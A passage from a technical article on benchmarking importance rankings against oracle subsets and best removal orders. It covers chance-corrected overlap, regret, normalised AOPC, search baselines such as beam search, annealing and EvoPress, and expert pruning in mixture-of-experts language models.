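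$$\frac{0.372 - 0.116}{0.740 - 0.116} = \frac{0.256}{0.624} = 41\%.$$

Dividing 0.372 by 0.740 without the correction would give 50%, which credits the method with overlap that a random ranking would also have.

| Test | Chance | Oracle | Leave-one-out | Partial-3 | Regression | Permutations | Exact Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, 10 units | 0.255 | 0.874 | 72% | 53% | 68% | 68% | 70% |
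| Keep, 20 units | 0.116 | 0.600 | 45% | 45% | 58% | 69% | not computed |
| Remove, 10 units | 0.255 | 1.000 | 89% | 84% | 89% | 89% | 92% |
| Remove, 20 units | 0.116 | 0.740 | 34% | 40% | 34% | 41% | not computed |

The correction changes how we interpret the keep results. Permutation sampling's share of the gap between the chance and oracle scores was 68% in the 10-unit layer and 69% in the 20-unit layer. The share hardly changed, even though the raw score fell from 0.676 to 0.452, because the chance and oracle scores fell too. Leave-one-out's share fell from 72% to 45%, so it did get worse at choosing units to keep.

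In the removal test, every method closed at least 84% of the gap in the 10-unit layer but at most 41% in the 20-unit layer, which is the closest test to light pruning of a wider layer. The regression and permutation methods did no better than that, although Adamczewski and colleagues call them "remarkably good".

These percentages are accurate only if the oracle score is the true maximum. If Adamczewski and colleagues built their oracle ranking to maximise shared units, the true maximum for removal in the 20-unit layer could be as high as 0.851, and permutation sampling's share could be as low as 35%. Anyone reporting a share should include the raw, oracle and chance scores so readers can recalculate it. The spread of random scores is also worth reporting. Once the oracle subsets are known, scoring another ranking doesn't require running the network, so researchers can score thousands of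 random rankings and count how many beat the method.

### Why regret belongs beside overlap

A ranking can have a low overlap score without damaging the network. Suppose a 20-unit layer contains 10 redundant units, and removing any five of them has no effect on true accuracy. Measurement error then determines which of them make up each recorded oracle subset. A ranking that puts these 10 units first, in any order, does no damage at budgets of one to five. But its prefixes and the recorded subsets are in effect random draws from the same 10 units, so its expected score is 0.255, the chance value for a 10-unit layer.

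Something similar may have happened in the 20-unit layer of LeNet-5. Near-ties would lower the methods' scores and also the oracle ranking's, because winners picked by measurement error are unlikely to be nested. Near-ties would also fit the better results in the keep test, since removing 15 to 19 of the 20 units should produce larger differences in accuracy and clearer winners. The published scores can't confirm this explanation, because they don't include the accuracy of any subset.

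Reporting the regret at each budget would show whether a low overlap with the oracle's set matters. This requires no extra evaluations if researchers saved the results of the exhaustive search. At a Jaccard index of 0.2, a regret of 0.1 percentage points would mean that the ranking produced a different set that was almost as good, while a regret of 10 points would mean that it removed something important.

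The four-unit example shows how regret and overlap can favour different methods. The leave-one-out scores for a, b, c and d are 2, 5, 5 and 20, which give the order a, b, c, d. The Shapley values of a and d are also 2 and 20, because their effects don't depend on the other units. Unit b lowers accuracy by 4 points if it joins before c and raises it by 5 if it joins after c. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so b's Shapley value is 0.5, and c has the same value by symmetry. The Shapley ranking is therefore b, c, a, d. Both methods tie b and c, but the order of those two units doesn't affect the results below.

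| Budget | Leave-one-out: Jaccard, regret | Shapley value: Jaccard, regret | Random ranking, on average: Jaccard, regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 points | 0, 3 points | 0.25, 6 points |
| 2 | 0.33, 6 points | 1, 0 points | 0.39, 13.5 points |
| 3 | 1, 0 points | 1, 0 points | 0.63, 16.5 points |

At a budget of two, leave-one-out has less overlap than a random ranking but less than half the regret. It removes a and b, which lowers accuracy by 7 points. Many random pairs share a unit with the oracle subset {b, c} but also include d, and removing d alone lowers accuracy by 20 points. At a budget of one, the Shapley ranking has no overlap but only half the regret of a random choice.

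As in the earlier comparison of these two orders, the winner depends on how we combine the budgets.

| Measure over budgets 1 to 3 | Random ranking | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Best ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index, equal weights | 0.421 | 0.778 | 0.667 | 0.778 |
| Jaccard index, weighted by size | 0.484 | 0.778 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Regret in points, equal weights | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

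With equal weights, leave-one-out closes 100% of the gap in the Jaccard index and the Shapley value closes 69%. With the size weights that Adamczewski and colleagues describe, leave-one-out closes 84% and the Shapley value closes 100%. The measured losses are the same in both cases, so the change in which method scores higher is due only to the weights.

Mean regret favours the Shapley value even with equal weights, because leave-one-out's one mistake costs 6 points and the Shapley value's costs 3.

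## Using the best possible removal curve as the bound

Researchers can compare removal curves instead of matching sets. They measure the loss after each removal in a ranking's order, average these losses, and compare the average with the best and worst averages any order could give. Most of this work concerns explanations of single predictions, where the units are the words of a text or the patches of an image. An exact search is feasible for short texts, and approximate searches can handle longer ones.

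### Averaging the removal curve

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a model assigns to its predicted class for an input $x$ with $N$ features. Let $D(R)$ be the fall in that probability when we delete the features in $R$ or replace them with a neutral value. If $R_i$ contains the first $i$ features in some order of removal, the *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC) of that order is

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(R_i).$$

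This is the total removal loss with equal weights, divided by the number of budgets. It therefore treats the unknown budget as equally likely to be any number of removals from 1 to $N$.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt et al., 2024) uses AOPC to define two common metrics. *Comprehensiveness* is the AOPC when we remove the most important features first. Higher values are better, because removing features that matter should change the prediction. *Sufficiency* is the AOPC when we remove the least important features first, so lower values are better. Other papers define sufficiency by keeping only the $k$ most important features, which gives the same inputs as removing the $N-k$ least important.

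Pruning also removes the least important units first, so its average removal loss is a sufficiency score. In the four-unit example, the average loss over budgets one to four is 8.75 points for the order a, b, c, d and 8 points for b, c, a, d, which is the lowest average any order can achieve.

Many studies measure only a few budgets. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, a 2026 paper on how pruning attention layers affects explanations, uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of words and word fragments. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses one to five tokens for short texts and 1% to 5% of the tokens for long ones. Each grid gives equal weight to the budgets on it and none to the rest. With the second grid, a method could order the lowest-ranked 95% of tokens in a long text at random without changing its score.

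### Why raw scores mislead across models

Edin and colleagues show with two small models that the same AOPC can be good for one model and unattainable for another. Each model has four features that are either present (1) or absent (0):

$$f_{\mathrm{OR}} = 0.7\,(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \lor x_4),$$
$$f_{\mathrm{AND}} = 0.7\,(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \land x_4).$$

An OR term loses its value only after both of its features are removed, while an AND term loses its value when either is removed. Both models output 1 when all four features are present. The following removal orders give the highest and lowest AOPC.

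| Model | Order of removal | Loss after 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR, highest | $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1 | 0.600 |
| OR, lowest | $x_1, x_3, x_4, x_2$ | 0, 0, 0.3, 1 | 0.325 |
| AND, highest | $x_1, x_3, x_2, x_4$ | 0.7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.925 |
| AND, lowest | $x_3, x_4, x_1, x_2$ | 0.3, 0.3, 1, 1 | 0.650 |

The worst order for the AND model has higher comprehensiveness than the best order for the OR model, so anyone who compared the two models on this metric would conclude that the AND model's explanations are better, whatever they were.

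Correct attributions can get different comprehensiveness scores even when features don't interact. In a linear model whose features contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the correct attributions score 0.75. If the contributions are 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 0.90, because the model relies mainly on one feature.

The OR model also shows how the two metrics can conflict. Suppose an explanation may name two features. Removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ lowers the output by 0.7, while removing $x_1$ and $x_3$ doesn't change it, so the first pair scores better on comprehensiveness. But keeping only $x_1$ and $x_2$ lowers the output by 0.3, while keeping only $x_1$ and $x_3$ doesn't change it, so the second pair scores better on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals can occur between any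 two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, which checks how well the attribution values predict changes in the output.

Even when we average over every budget, no single ranking on the OR model reaches both the best possible comprehensiveness and the best possible sufficiency. The order with the best comprehensiveness, 0.6, has a sufficiency of 0.4 when we reverse it, while the best possible sufficiency is 0.325.

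### Normalising by the best and worst orders

Edin and colleagues rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

The best comprehensiveness is then 1 and the best sufficiency is 0. The formula in their paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give scores from −1 to 0, but their algorithm subtracts the lower limit, as the formula here does.

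*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the name "normalized AOPC" for a different measure, which divides each loss by the loss from removing every feature. That total loss is 1 in the OR and AND models, so this division would leave their scores unchanged and their ranges would still differ.

Edin and colleagues found the limits for texts of up to 12 words by trying every removal order, although dynamic programming would find the same limits with far less computation. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit on comprehensiveness was about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the first model and poor for the second.

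For longer texts they use *beam search*. It starts with an empty order. At each step it extends every order it has kept by each remaining feature, then keeps the $B$ partial orders with the best total so far, until the orders are complete. Finding both limits takes about $BN^2$ evaluations of the model. They choose $B$ by doubling it until the limits stop changing. A beam of 5 was enough on four of the five collections of longer texts, but the news articles in AG-News needed 1,000. With a beam of 5, a text of 100 features took about a minute on one graphics processor, and a text of 512 took about ten minutes.

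They suspect that AG-News needs a wider beam because some words only matter when removed together. The OR model shows how this could happen. Removing any one feature doesn't lower the output, so all four first steps tie. A beam of width one that started with $x_3$ would remove $x_4$ next and finish with an AOPC of 0.4, below the true maximum of 0.6. The published algorithm also keeps different orders of the same features as separate entries. Keeping only the best order of each set would leave room in the beam for more sets without extra computation.

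Beam search can underestimate the true range but not overestimate it, because every limit it reports comes from an actual removal order. If an attribution method finds an order that the search missed, its normalised score can exceed 1.

Edin and colleagues then used Kendall's rank correlation to test how much normalisation changes the rankings of models and of attribution methods. This correlation is the share of pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders.

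| Texts | Comprehensiveness: models | Comprehensiveness: methods | Sufficiency: models | Sufficiency: methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalisation changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception is sufficiency on SNLI, where the ranking of models didn't change. The paper lists only three models each for SNLI and AG-News, so the results on those two datasets are weaker evidence about models in general.

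Normalisation changes the methods' rankings little because, for a single model and input, it subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same number, which preserves their order. It can reorder methods only when scores are averaged over many inputs, because it gives more weight to inputs where the range is narrow. Edin and colleagues therefore recommend skipping it when the only aim is to rank methods on one model. They found eleven studies that compared unnormalised scores across models, and argue that those conclusions may need to be re-examined. The same concern applies to comparisons before and after pruning, since removing attention layers can change the limits.

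### Where a random order falls

Normalising fixes the two ends of the scale but not the score of a random order. For the toy models, we can calculate a random order's expected loss at each set size by averaging the loss over every set of that size.

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC | Random order, on average | Random order, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, spread out | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
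| Linear, concentrated | 0.350 | 0.900 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| OR | 0.325 | 0.600 | 0.417 | 0.33 |
| AND | 0.650 | 0.925 | 0.833 | 0.67 |

A random order is always halfway between the limits in a linear model. It gets a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.33 on the OR model and 0.67 on the AND model, so a method that uses no information about either model would appear twice as good on the AND model. In the four-unit pruning example, random removal gets a normalised loss of 0.52 and leave-one-out gets 0.05, where 0 is best.

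This complicates one of Edin and colleagues' results. After normalisation, the comprehensiveness of DecompX, an attribution method for transformers, was 0.75 on one model of film reviews and 0.44 on another. They suggest that the second model works in ways that don't fit the assumptions behind current attribution methods. But different chance levels might also explain part of the gap. They could check this by normalising the scores of random orders.

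Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness fixes the chance level at zero. In a random ranking, every order is as likely as its reverse, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency are equal on average. The highest attainable difference still varies between models, and it can't be found by subtracting the separate limits. On the OR model, that subtraction gives 0.6 − 0.325 = 0.275, but the best that one ranking can do is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

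### Searching for the best order

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared search methods with attribution methods on text classifiers, allowing each method up to 1,000 passes through the model. Their best search starts from ten random sets of words, repeatedly tries swapping a selected word for an unselected one, and keeps the swap if the score improves. They compared it with LIME, which removes random groups of words and fits a linear model to the results.

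The search beat LIME on sufficiency in every comparison, and even random search beat LIME in nine of ten. Exhaustive search, which checks every set, was also feasible on very short film reviews. There, the standard models' average comprehensiveness was 56.29 percentage points with exhaustive search, 56.28 with the paper's search and 52.42 with LIME.

However, Hase and colleagues searched for a separate set at each of four sizes, and those sets need not be nested. Some of LIME's 3.87-point shortfall may therefore be unavoidable for any single ranking. Separate searches also take more computation, since LIME's one ranking supplies a set of every size. When the four sizes had to share 1,000 passes, search methods won 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME won 8.

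Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, instead used beam search to look for a single order that maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency for a model that classifies film-review sentences as positive or negative. The last column below shows the share of the gap closed, using the earlier formula with the beam-search result in place of the true maximum.

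| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 100% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 90% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 | 80% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 | 67% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 | 65% |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 | 30% |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 | 0% |

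If beam search missed the best order, the true shares are slightly lower. Zhou and Shah found little improvement beyond a beam of 10. Their beam of 100 took 4.37 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 for LIME. Even a beam of one, which took 0.38 seconds, scored 0.697.

### The best deletion order for images

Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, use a method called TRACE to look for the best order in which to delete patches of an image. Deletion metrics use only the order of the attribution values, so finding the best explanation means finding the best of the $t!$ orders of $t$ patches. Their main objective is the same difference that Zhou and Shah use, summed over budgets instead of averaged.

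They argue that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof turns the travelling salesman problem into a deletion problem by setting the model's output after each deletion to the distance between two consecutive cities. This doesn't work because that distance depends on the order of the cities, while the model's output depends only on which patches remain.

The conclusion is still correct, and a different construction proves it. Let each patch represent a vertex in a graph, and let the model output 0 when exactly $k$ patches remain and every two of their vertices share an edge, and 1 otherwise. A small neural network can compute this. Some removal order then does better than the rest exactly when the graph contains $k$ vertices that all share edges with each other. Deciding whether a graph has such a group is the clique problem, which is NP-hard.

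TRACE uses *simulated annealing*. It starts with a random order and repeatedly tries swapping two patches. It always accepts a swap that improves the score, and accepts one that changes the score by $\delta < 0$ with probability $e^{\delta/T}$. The temperature $T$ falls by 0.1% at each step, so the search explores widely at first and accepts fewer harmful swaps later.

With ResNet-18 and images cut into 49 patches, TRACE ran 5,000 steps in about 200 seconds per image and reached a score of 31.69. The best of the eight existing attribution methods, Grad-CAM, scored 16.24. Across six networks and three ways of replacing deleted patches, the best existing method reached 37% to 60% of TRACE's score. Random orders score zero on average, so these percentages need no correction for chance.

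A greedy search scored 27.09 in under a second, but it optimised only the half of the objective in which the least important patches are removed first. Wang and Wang write that greedy selection can't be applied to the full difference. But Zhou and Shah's beam search with a beam width of one is a greedy search on the full difference, so the published comparison may understate what a greedy search can achieve.

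Wang and Wang checked whether annealing comes close to the true optimum by cutting images into 16 patches and searching all the subsets of each size. The curve through the best subsets bounds every order's curve, and an order can match it everywhere only if those subsets are nested. The annealed order's curve was almost indistinguishable from this bound, so annealing had nearly found the best order.

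The loss from using one order for every budget was also very small here, unlike in the examples built to produce large conflicts. The best subsets may still not be nested, because removing different subsets can do similar damage. Sixteen large patches are also an easy case. The same comparison would be useful for the 20-unit layer that Adamczewski and colleagues tested, where the loss in accuracy from using one order is unknown.

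*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) states that, under a monotonicity assumption, the order with the best area also gives the best subset of every size. The example with units u, v and w showed that the usual kind of monotonicity doesn't guarantee this.

### Patch size and replacement values

The limits also depend on what replaces a deleted feature. In a linear model, removing a feature changes the output by its weight times the change in its value. Suppose two features have weights of 1 and values of 3 and 2. Replacing them with zeros lowers the output by 3 and 2 respectively, so the first is more important. Replacing them with 2 and 0 instead lowers it by 1 and 2, which reverses the order. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) derives the best deletion order for a linear model from these products and shows that it is also the best order for adding features back.

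Wang and Wang tried replacing patches with black (zeros), the average colour and a blurred copy of the image. For ResNet-18, TRACE scored 31.69, 32.51 and 33.84 respectively, and they conclude that the choice hardly matters when the patches are large. Their results mostly support this. In five of the six networks, the same existing method came first with all three replacements. The exception was AlexNet, where TRACE's score was 23% higher with blurring than with zeros, and the best existing method also changed. Similar scores don't show that the best orders are similar, because that would require comparing the orders themselves.

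Patch size matters more. When Wang and Wang deleted random parts of an image, small patches lowered the model's confidence faster than large ones covering the same area. They attribute this to small holes making the image less like the model's training images. The gap between replacing patches with zeros and blurring them also shrank as the patches grew. They therefore recommend deleting patches instead of single pixels, although this makes the explanation coarser.

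Wang and Wang also found that orders optimised only for comprehensiveness did very badly on sufficiency. Such an order can start with patches whose removal disrupts the model's prediction, even if those patches aren't needed to recognise the object. Orders optimised for sufficiency did well on both tests. They recommend using the combined difference first, sufficiency second, and comprehensiveness alone only with great care.

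### Should the best order be the explanation?

Zhou and Shah ask why anyone would use an explanation other than the one that maximises a metric, if that metric measures the quality of an explanation. Leave-one-out is optimal by definition on two other metrics. One checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the model's decision, and the other correlates the attribution values with the effect of removing each word separately.

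The usual objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains how this can happen gradually. A score may track quality well among existing methods, but that relationship may not hold for new methods designed to raise the score.

Zhou and Shah tested the objection in four ways.

- **Other metrics.** Following the beam-search order, they had to remove 25.2% of the words to change the decision, compared with 28.1% for LIME. LIME did better on the correlation with single-word removals, 0.527 to 0.438.
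- **Noise.** They shuffled the ranks slightly, because an order that exploited quirks of particular partial sentences should then deteriorate sharply. It deteriorated a little faster than the others but still scored best.
- **Planted cues.** They gave reviews random labels, planted words that revealed the labels, and trained new models that had to rely on those words.
- **Sentiment.** They compared the attributions with human ratings of how positive each word is. Beam search had the second-highest correlation, after LIME.

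The first test is weak evidence, because counting the words needed to change a decision is closely related to comprehensiveness. The planted cues are a better test, since the explanation method has no access to the answer. Averaged over six versions of that test, the top-ranked words were planted cues 79% of the time for both beam search and LIME. Beam search was better when the cue was a whole sentence added to only one class of review, and SHAP was better when the cues were small word substitutions. Overall, beam search scored higher on the metric it optimised but was no better or worse at finding what the model used.

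Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show a more serious failure. They put a classifier inside a wrapper that detects whether words are missing. The wrapper returns the original prediction for complete reviews, but returns almost no confidence in that prediction when the highlighted words are missing. This raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for one attribution method without changing its explanations or the classifier's accuracy. The score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the wrapper.

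These results are compatible with those of Zhou and Shah, who changed the explanation for a fixed model, whereas Hsia and colleagues changed only the model. Their attack is therefore a reason to distrust comparisons between models, especially if developers could train a model to score well. Normalisation might not detect the attack, because the wrapper could also change the losses for other removal orders, and therefore the limits.

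Even with a fixed model, a high score may not describe how the model reached its original answer. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises the curve for adding pixels back, then examines the network's internal activity. It studies cases where the score stays high but the network now relies on different internal features.

Hase and colleagues discuss a simple example of this problem, which De Cao and colleagues had raised against search methods. A model decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest set of digits that preserves the model's answer returns a single 8, even though the model counts every digit. Hase and colleagues reply that the search met its objective. If the result is unsatisfactory, they argue, the objective is wrong, and researchers should define what it means for the model to "use" a digit and search for that instead.

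Several direct search methods have since appeared. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes versions that handle object detection and that avoid rescoring every remaining region after each choice. The paper reports that search can outperform heat maps on deletion and insertion metrics, which is expected because search optimises those metrics.

Zhou and Shah's question is easier to answer for pruning than for explanation. Developers want to minimise the removal loss, so they should prune with the oracle ranking if they can compute it on representative data. An importance score is useful when computing that ranking would take too long. An explanation is meant to show why a model gave its answer, and the order that changes the output fastest may not show that.

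## Benchmarks for models too large to search exhaustively

When a model has too many subsets for researchers to test them all, they use a heuristic search, which tests some and keeps the best. That subset may not be the oracle subset, so an attribution method could beat its removal loss, and a method that matches it may still be far from the optimum.

### What a heuristic reference can prove

Let $H_K$ be the best set of $K$ units that a search has found, and $P_K$ a ranking's prefix. No set does less damage than the oracle subset, so $D(H_K) \ge D(O_K)$ and

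$$D(P_K) - D(H_K) \;\le\; D(P_K) - D(O_K).$$

The left side is the regret measured against the search, and the right side is the true regret. We can therefore use a heuristic reference to prove that a ranking is bad, but not that it is good. For example, a prefix that lowers accuracy by 10 points more than $H_K$ does has a true regret of at least 10 points, but the true regret of a prefix that lowers accuracy by the same amount as $H_K$ is unknown.

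Both failures occur in the four-unit example. A greedy search removes a, then b, then c. Leave-one-out produces the same order, so it would appear perfect, although removing a and b does 6 points more damage than removing the best pair. The Shapley ranking removes b and c first, so its regret at a budget of two would be −6 points.

A weak reference also inflates the share of the gap closed. If performance drops 12 points with random removal, 4 with a method's ranking and 3 with the best set found, the method appears to close 89% of the gap. If the smallest possible drop is actually 0, the method closes only 67%.

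Overlap is harder to interpret than regret here, because a prefix that shares few units with $H_K$ may be either worse or better than $H_K$. Removal loss should therefore be the main measure.

### Exhaustive search within each layer

One way to keep a true optimum is to search a smaller part of the model. In *Not All Experts are Equal*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight experts in each of its 32 layers, one layer at a time. They tried all 28 ways to keep six experts in a layer and all 70 ways to keep four. For each number of experts, they kept the set with the lowest reconstruction error, the difference between the layer's original output and its pruned output. The search took about 30 minutes for six experts and 90 minutes for four. Searching the layers jointly for six experts would mean choosing among $28^{32}$, or about $2 \times 10^{46}$,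 combinations.

The chosen sets are optimal for each layer's reconstruction error on the text used in the search, but not necessarily for the accuracy of the whole network. Keeping the chosen six experts per layer lowered average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 67.6% to 64.2%, compared with 63.0% for random experts and 60.8% for the most frequently used ones. On MMLU, however, random experts did better than the chosen sets in all four comparisons (two versions of the model at two budgets each).

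The choice of text mattered more. When Lu and colleagues switched from general web text to mathematics problems, the search kept the same six experts as before in only four layers, compared with about one expected by chance. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 41.0% to 51.3%.

In *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026) compared exact searches of Mixtral with importance scores. One exact search used Lu and colleagues' error measure, and two used the paper's own measures. They also tested OptEP, an approximate search that gives each expert a number between 0 and 1, adjusts the numbers over 50 steps to reduce the error, and keeps the experts with the highest numbers. EASY-EP and REAP are importance scores based on how strongly the model selects an expert and how large that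 expert's output is.

| Method | Maths, 4 experts kept | Maths, 6 kept | Code, 4 kept | Code, 6 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, Lu and colleagues' error | 12.0% | 25.0% | 28.5% | 43.9% |
| Exact, unweighted error | 12.4% | 21.6% | 28.6% | 46.4% |
| Exact, weighted error | 14.6% | 23.1% | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| OptEP, unweighted error | 14.0% | 24.6% | 28.0% | 47.5% |
| OptEP, weighted error | 12.9% | 25.3% | 30.3% | 47.6% |
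| EASY-EP | 7.0% | 25.3% | 28.7% | 47.6% |
| REAP | 11.5% | 23.6% | 25.1% | 44.5% |

EASY-EP beat all three exact searches in three of the four columns, although its lead was only about 0.1 points with four experts kept for code. OptEP beat the exact search that minimizes the same error in six of eight comparisons, so the set of experts with the lowest reconstruction error is not always the most accurate. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues take the similar accuracies as evidence that OptEP approximates the exact search well, but comparing the reconstruction errors would test this more directly.

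The mathematics explains why the two goals differ. Let $R_l$ be the part of layer $l$'s output that pruning removes, $g_l$ the gradient of the network's loss $E$ with respect to that output, and $H_l$ the matching curvature. *OMP-MoE* (2026) uses the approximation

$$\Delta E \approx -\sum_l \langle g_l, R_l\rangle + \tfrac12\sum_l R_l^\top H_l R_l.$$

If $g_l$ and $H_l$ have norms of at most $G_l$ and $\beta_l$, the right side is at most $\sum_l \bigl(G_l\lVert R_l\rVert + \tfrac12\beta_l\lVert R_l\rVert^2\bigr)$. Reducing the reconstruction error lowers this bound, but the change in loss also depends on the error's direction, so a large error can do less damage than a small one. The approximation also leaves out interactions between errors in different layers.

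Searching only small budgets also gives exact answers for those budgets, though not for larger ones, and it can measure the whole network's performance directly. Testing every way to remove up to four of 32 layers takes 41,448 evaluations, and testing every way to remove up to two of 128 experts takes 8,256.

### Lower bounds without testing every subset

Branch and bound can prove that a set is the best without testing all the others. It builds sets one unit at a time and calculates a lower bound on the loss of every larger set that contains the current one. If the bound is higher than the loss of the best complete set found so far, the search can skip all those larger sets.

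The simplest bound assumes that removing more units never lowers the loss, so the loss from removing one set is a lower bound for every set containing it. This assumption can fail badly. *EvoPress* (Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing some of the blocks of Llama-3-8B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.54 to 188.01, but removing further blocks brought it down to 24.39. Branch and bound using this bound could have discarded the better network without testing it. For the same reason, an exact result for four removals doesn't give a lower bound for ten.

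Some layers have enough structure for a valid bound. Suppose a layer adds up its units' outputs $c_i(x)$. Let $z_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ is removed and 0 if it is kept. The mean squared reconstruction error is then

$$Q(z) = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,z_i z_j, \qquad M_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[c_i(x)\cdot c_j(x)\bigr].$$

Finding the best $z$ with exactly $K$ ones is an integer programme. If we allow the entries of $z$ to be fractions between 0 and 1, the problem becomes convex, and standard software can solve it exactly. The fractional minimum is a lower bound on the minimum for whole units.

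For example, suppose three units always output 2, 3 and −3, and we must remove one. Removing the first gives an error of 4, and removing either of the others gives 9. The fractional solution removes half of the second and half of the third, which cancel, so the lower bound is 0 and the optimum lies between 0 and 4. The solver then considers removing and keeping the first unit as separate cases. Removing it gives an error of 4. Keeping it still allows the half-and-half solution, so the solver splits that case again by removing or keeping the second unit, and both options give 9. This proves that the optimum is 4. If the solver stops before finishing the proof, it can still report the range that contains the optimum.

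This bound applies to reconstruction error, not accuracy. It also doesn't apply directly to Mixtral, which reroutes tokens when their highest-scoring experts are missing. OptEP also uses fractions, but it replaces the model's routing with a smooth approximation, so its result isn't a lower bound.

### Heuristic searches over layers and experts

EvoPress looks for the best set of a fixed size by evolutionary search. It starts with a random set and makes several copies, each with one to three swaps between removed and kept units. It tests the copies on a little text and retests the best ones on more. The best copy replaces the current set only if it brings the pruned model's predictions closer to the original model's.

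Sieberling and colleagues checked EvoPress against an exhaustive search. Like Su and colleagues, they removed six of 16 pairs of neighbouring blocks, here from Llama-3-8B, which gave 8,008 possible sets. EvoPress found the best set after 56 evaluations, while 56 randomly chosen sets would have had a 0.7% chance of including it. This is good evidence that EvoPress works when blocks are removed in pairs, but their main experiments remove attention and feed-forward modules separately, which creates far more combinations.

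The search provably finds the optimum quickly when the objective is linear, meaning each unit contributes a fixed amount. But sorting the leave-one-out scores solves that problem exactly, with one evaluation per unit. The proof doesn't cover interacting units, which are the reason for using a search.

In a separate test, they ran the search for how many weights to delete from each layer 16 times and got very similar results. They suggest that local optima, sets that no small change improves, aren't a serious problem. However, their stated procedure starts this kind of search from the same uniform setting, so the runs could all have reached the same local optimum. Similar results from different starting points would be stronger evidence.

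Although the search isn't guaranteed to find the best ranking, it shows how far some importance scores fall short. The table gives the perplexity of Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia text, which is 5.21 before pruning.

| Share of blocks removed | EvoPress | Leave-one-out | Similarity of each block's input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 6.42 | 7.68 | 8.86 |
| 25% | 9.15 | 13.86 | 23.41 |
| 37.5% | 17.98 | 35.37 | 70.94 |

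Leave-one-out's shortfall grew from 1.26 to 17.39. Some of this may be because EvoPress could remove half a block, although it also beat the scores on another model when it could remove only whole blocks. EvoPress also searches separately at each budget, so there may be no single ranking that can match all its results.

OptEP produces a single ranking because it uses the number of experts to keep only at the last step. It could therefore serve as a reference for models with 128 experts per layer, where there are about $2.4 \times 10^{37}$ ways to keep half of one layer's experts. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 experts kept, the unweighted version of OptEP scored 88.4% on mathematics problems, while REAP, the best-performing importance score, reached 76.1%. REAP was therefore at least 12 points below the best possible choice on this test. With 48 experts kept, EASY-EP scored 93.7%, slightly above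 both versions of OptEP.

Greedy removal also gives a single ranking. Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025), in *C-SWAP*, found that rankings computed once on the intact network deteriorate when many neurons are removed. They write that the neurons would ideally be ranked again after every removal, and call this "nearly optimal" without proof. The example with u, v and w shows that greedy removal can be far from optimal. It also takes $n(n+1)/2$ evaluations, or 8.9 million for the 4,224 channels of VGG-16.

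Bauvin and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation because it tests each neuron only once. It works backwards from the last layers and deletes each neuron immediately after testing it, unless the removal significantly harms the predictions for at least one class. The order of removal depends partly on where the neurons are in the network, so it makes a poor reference ranking.

### Faster rankings of image regions

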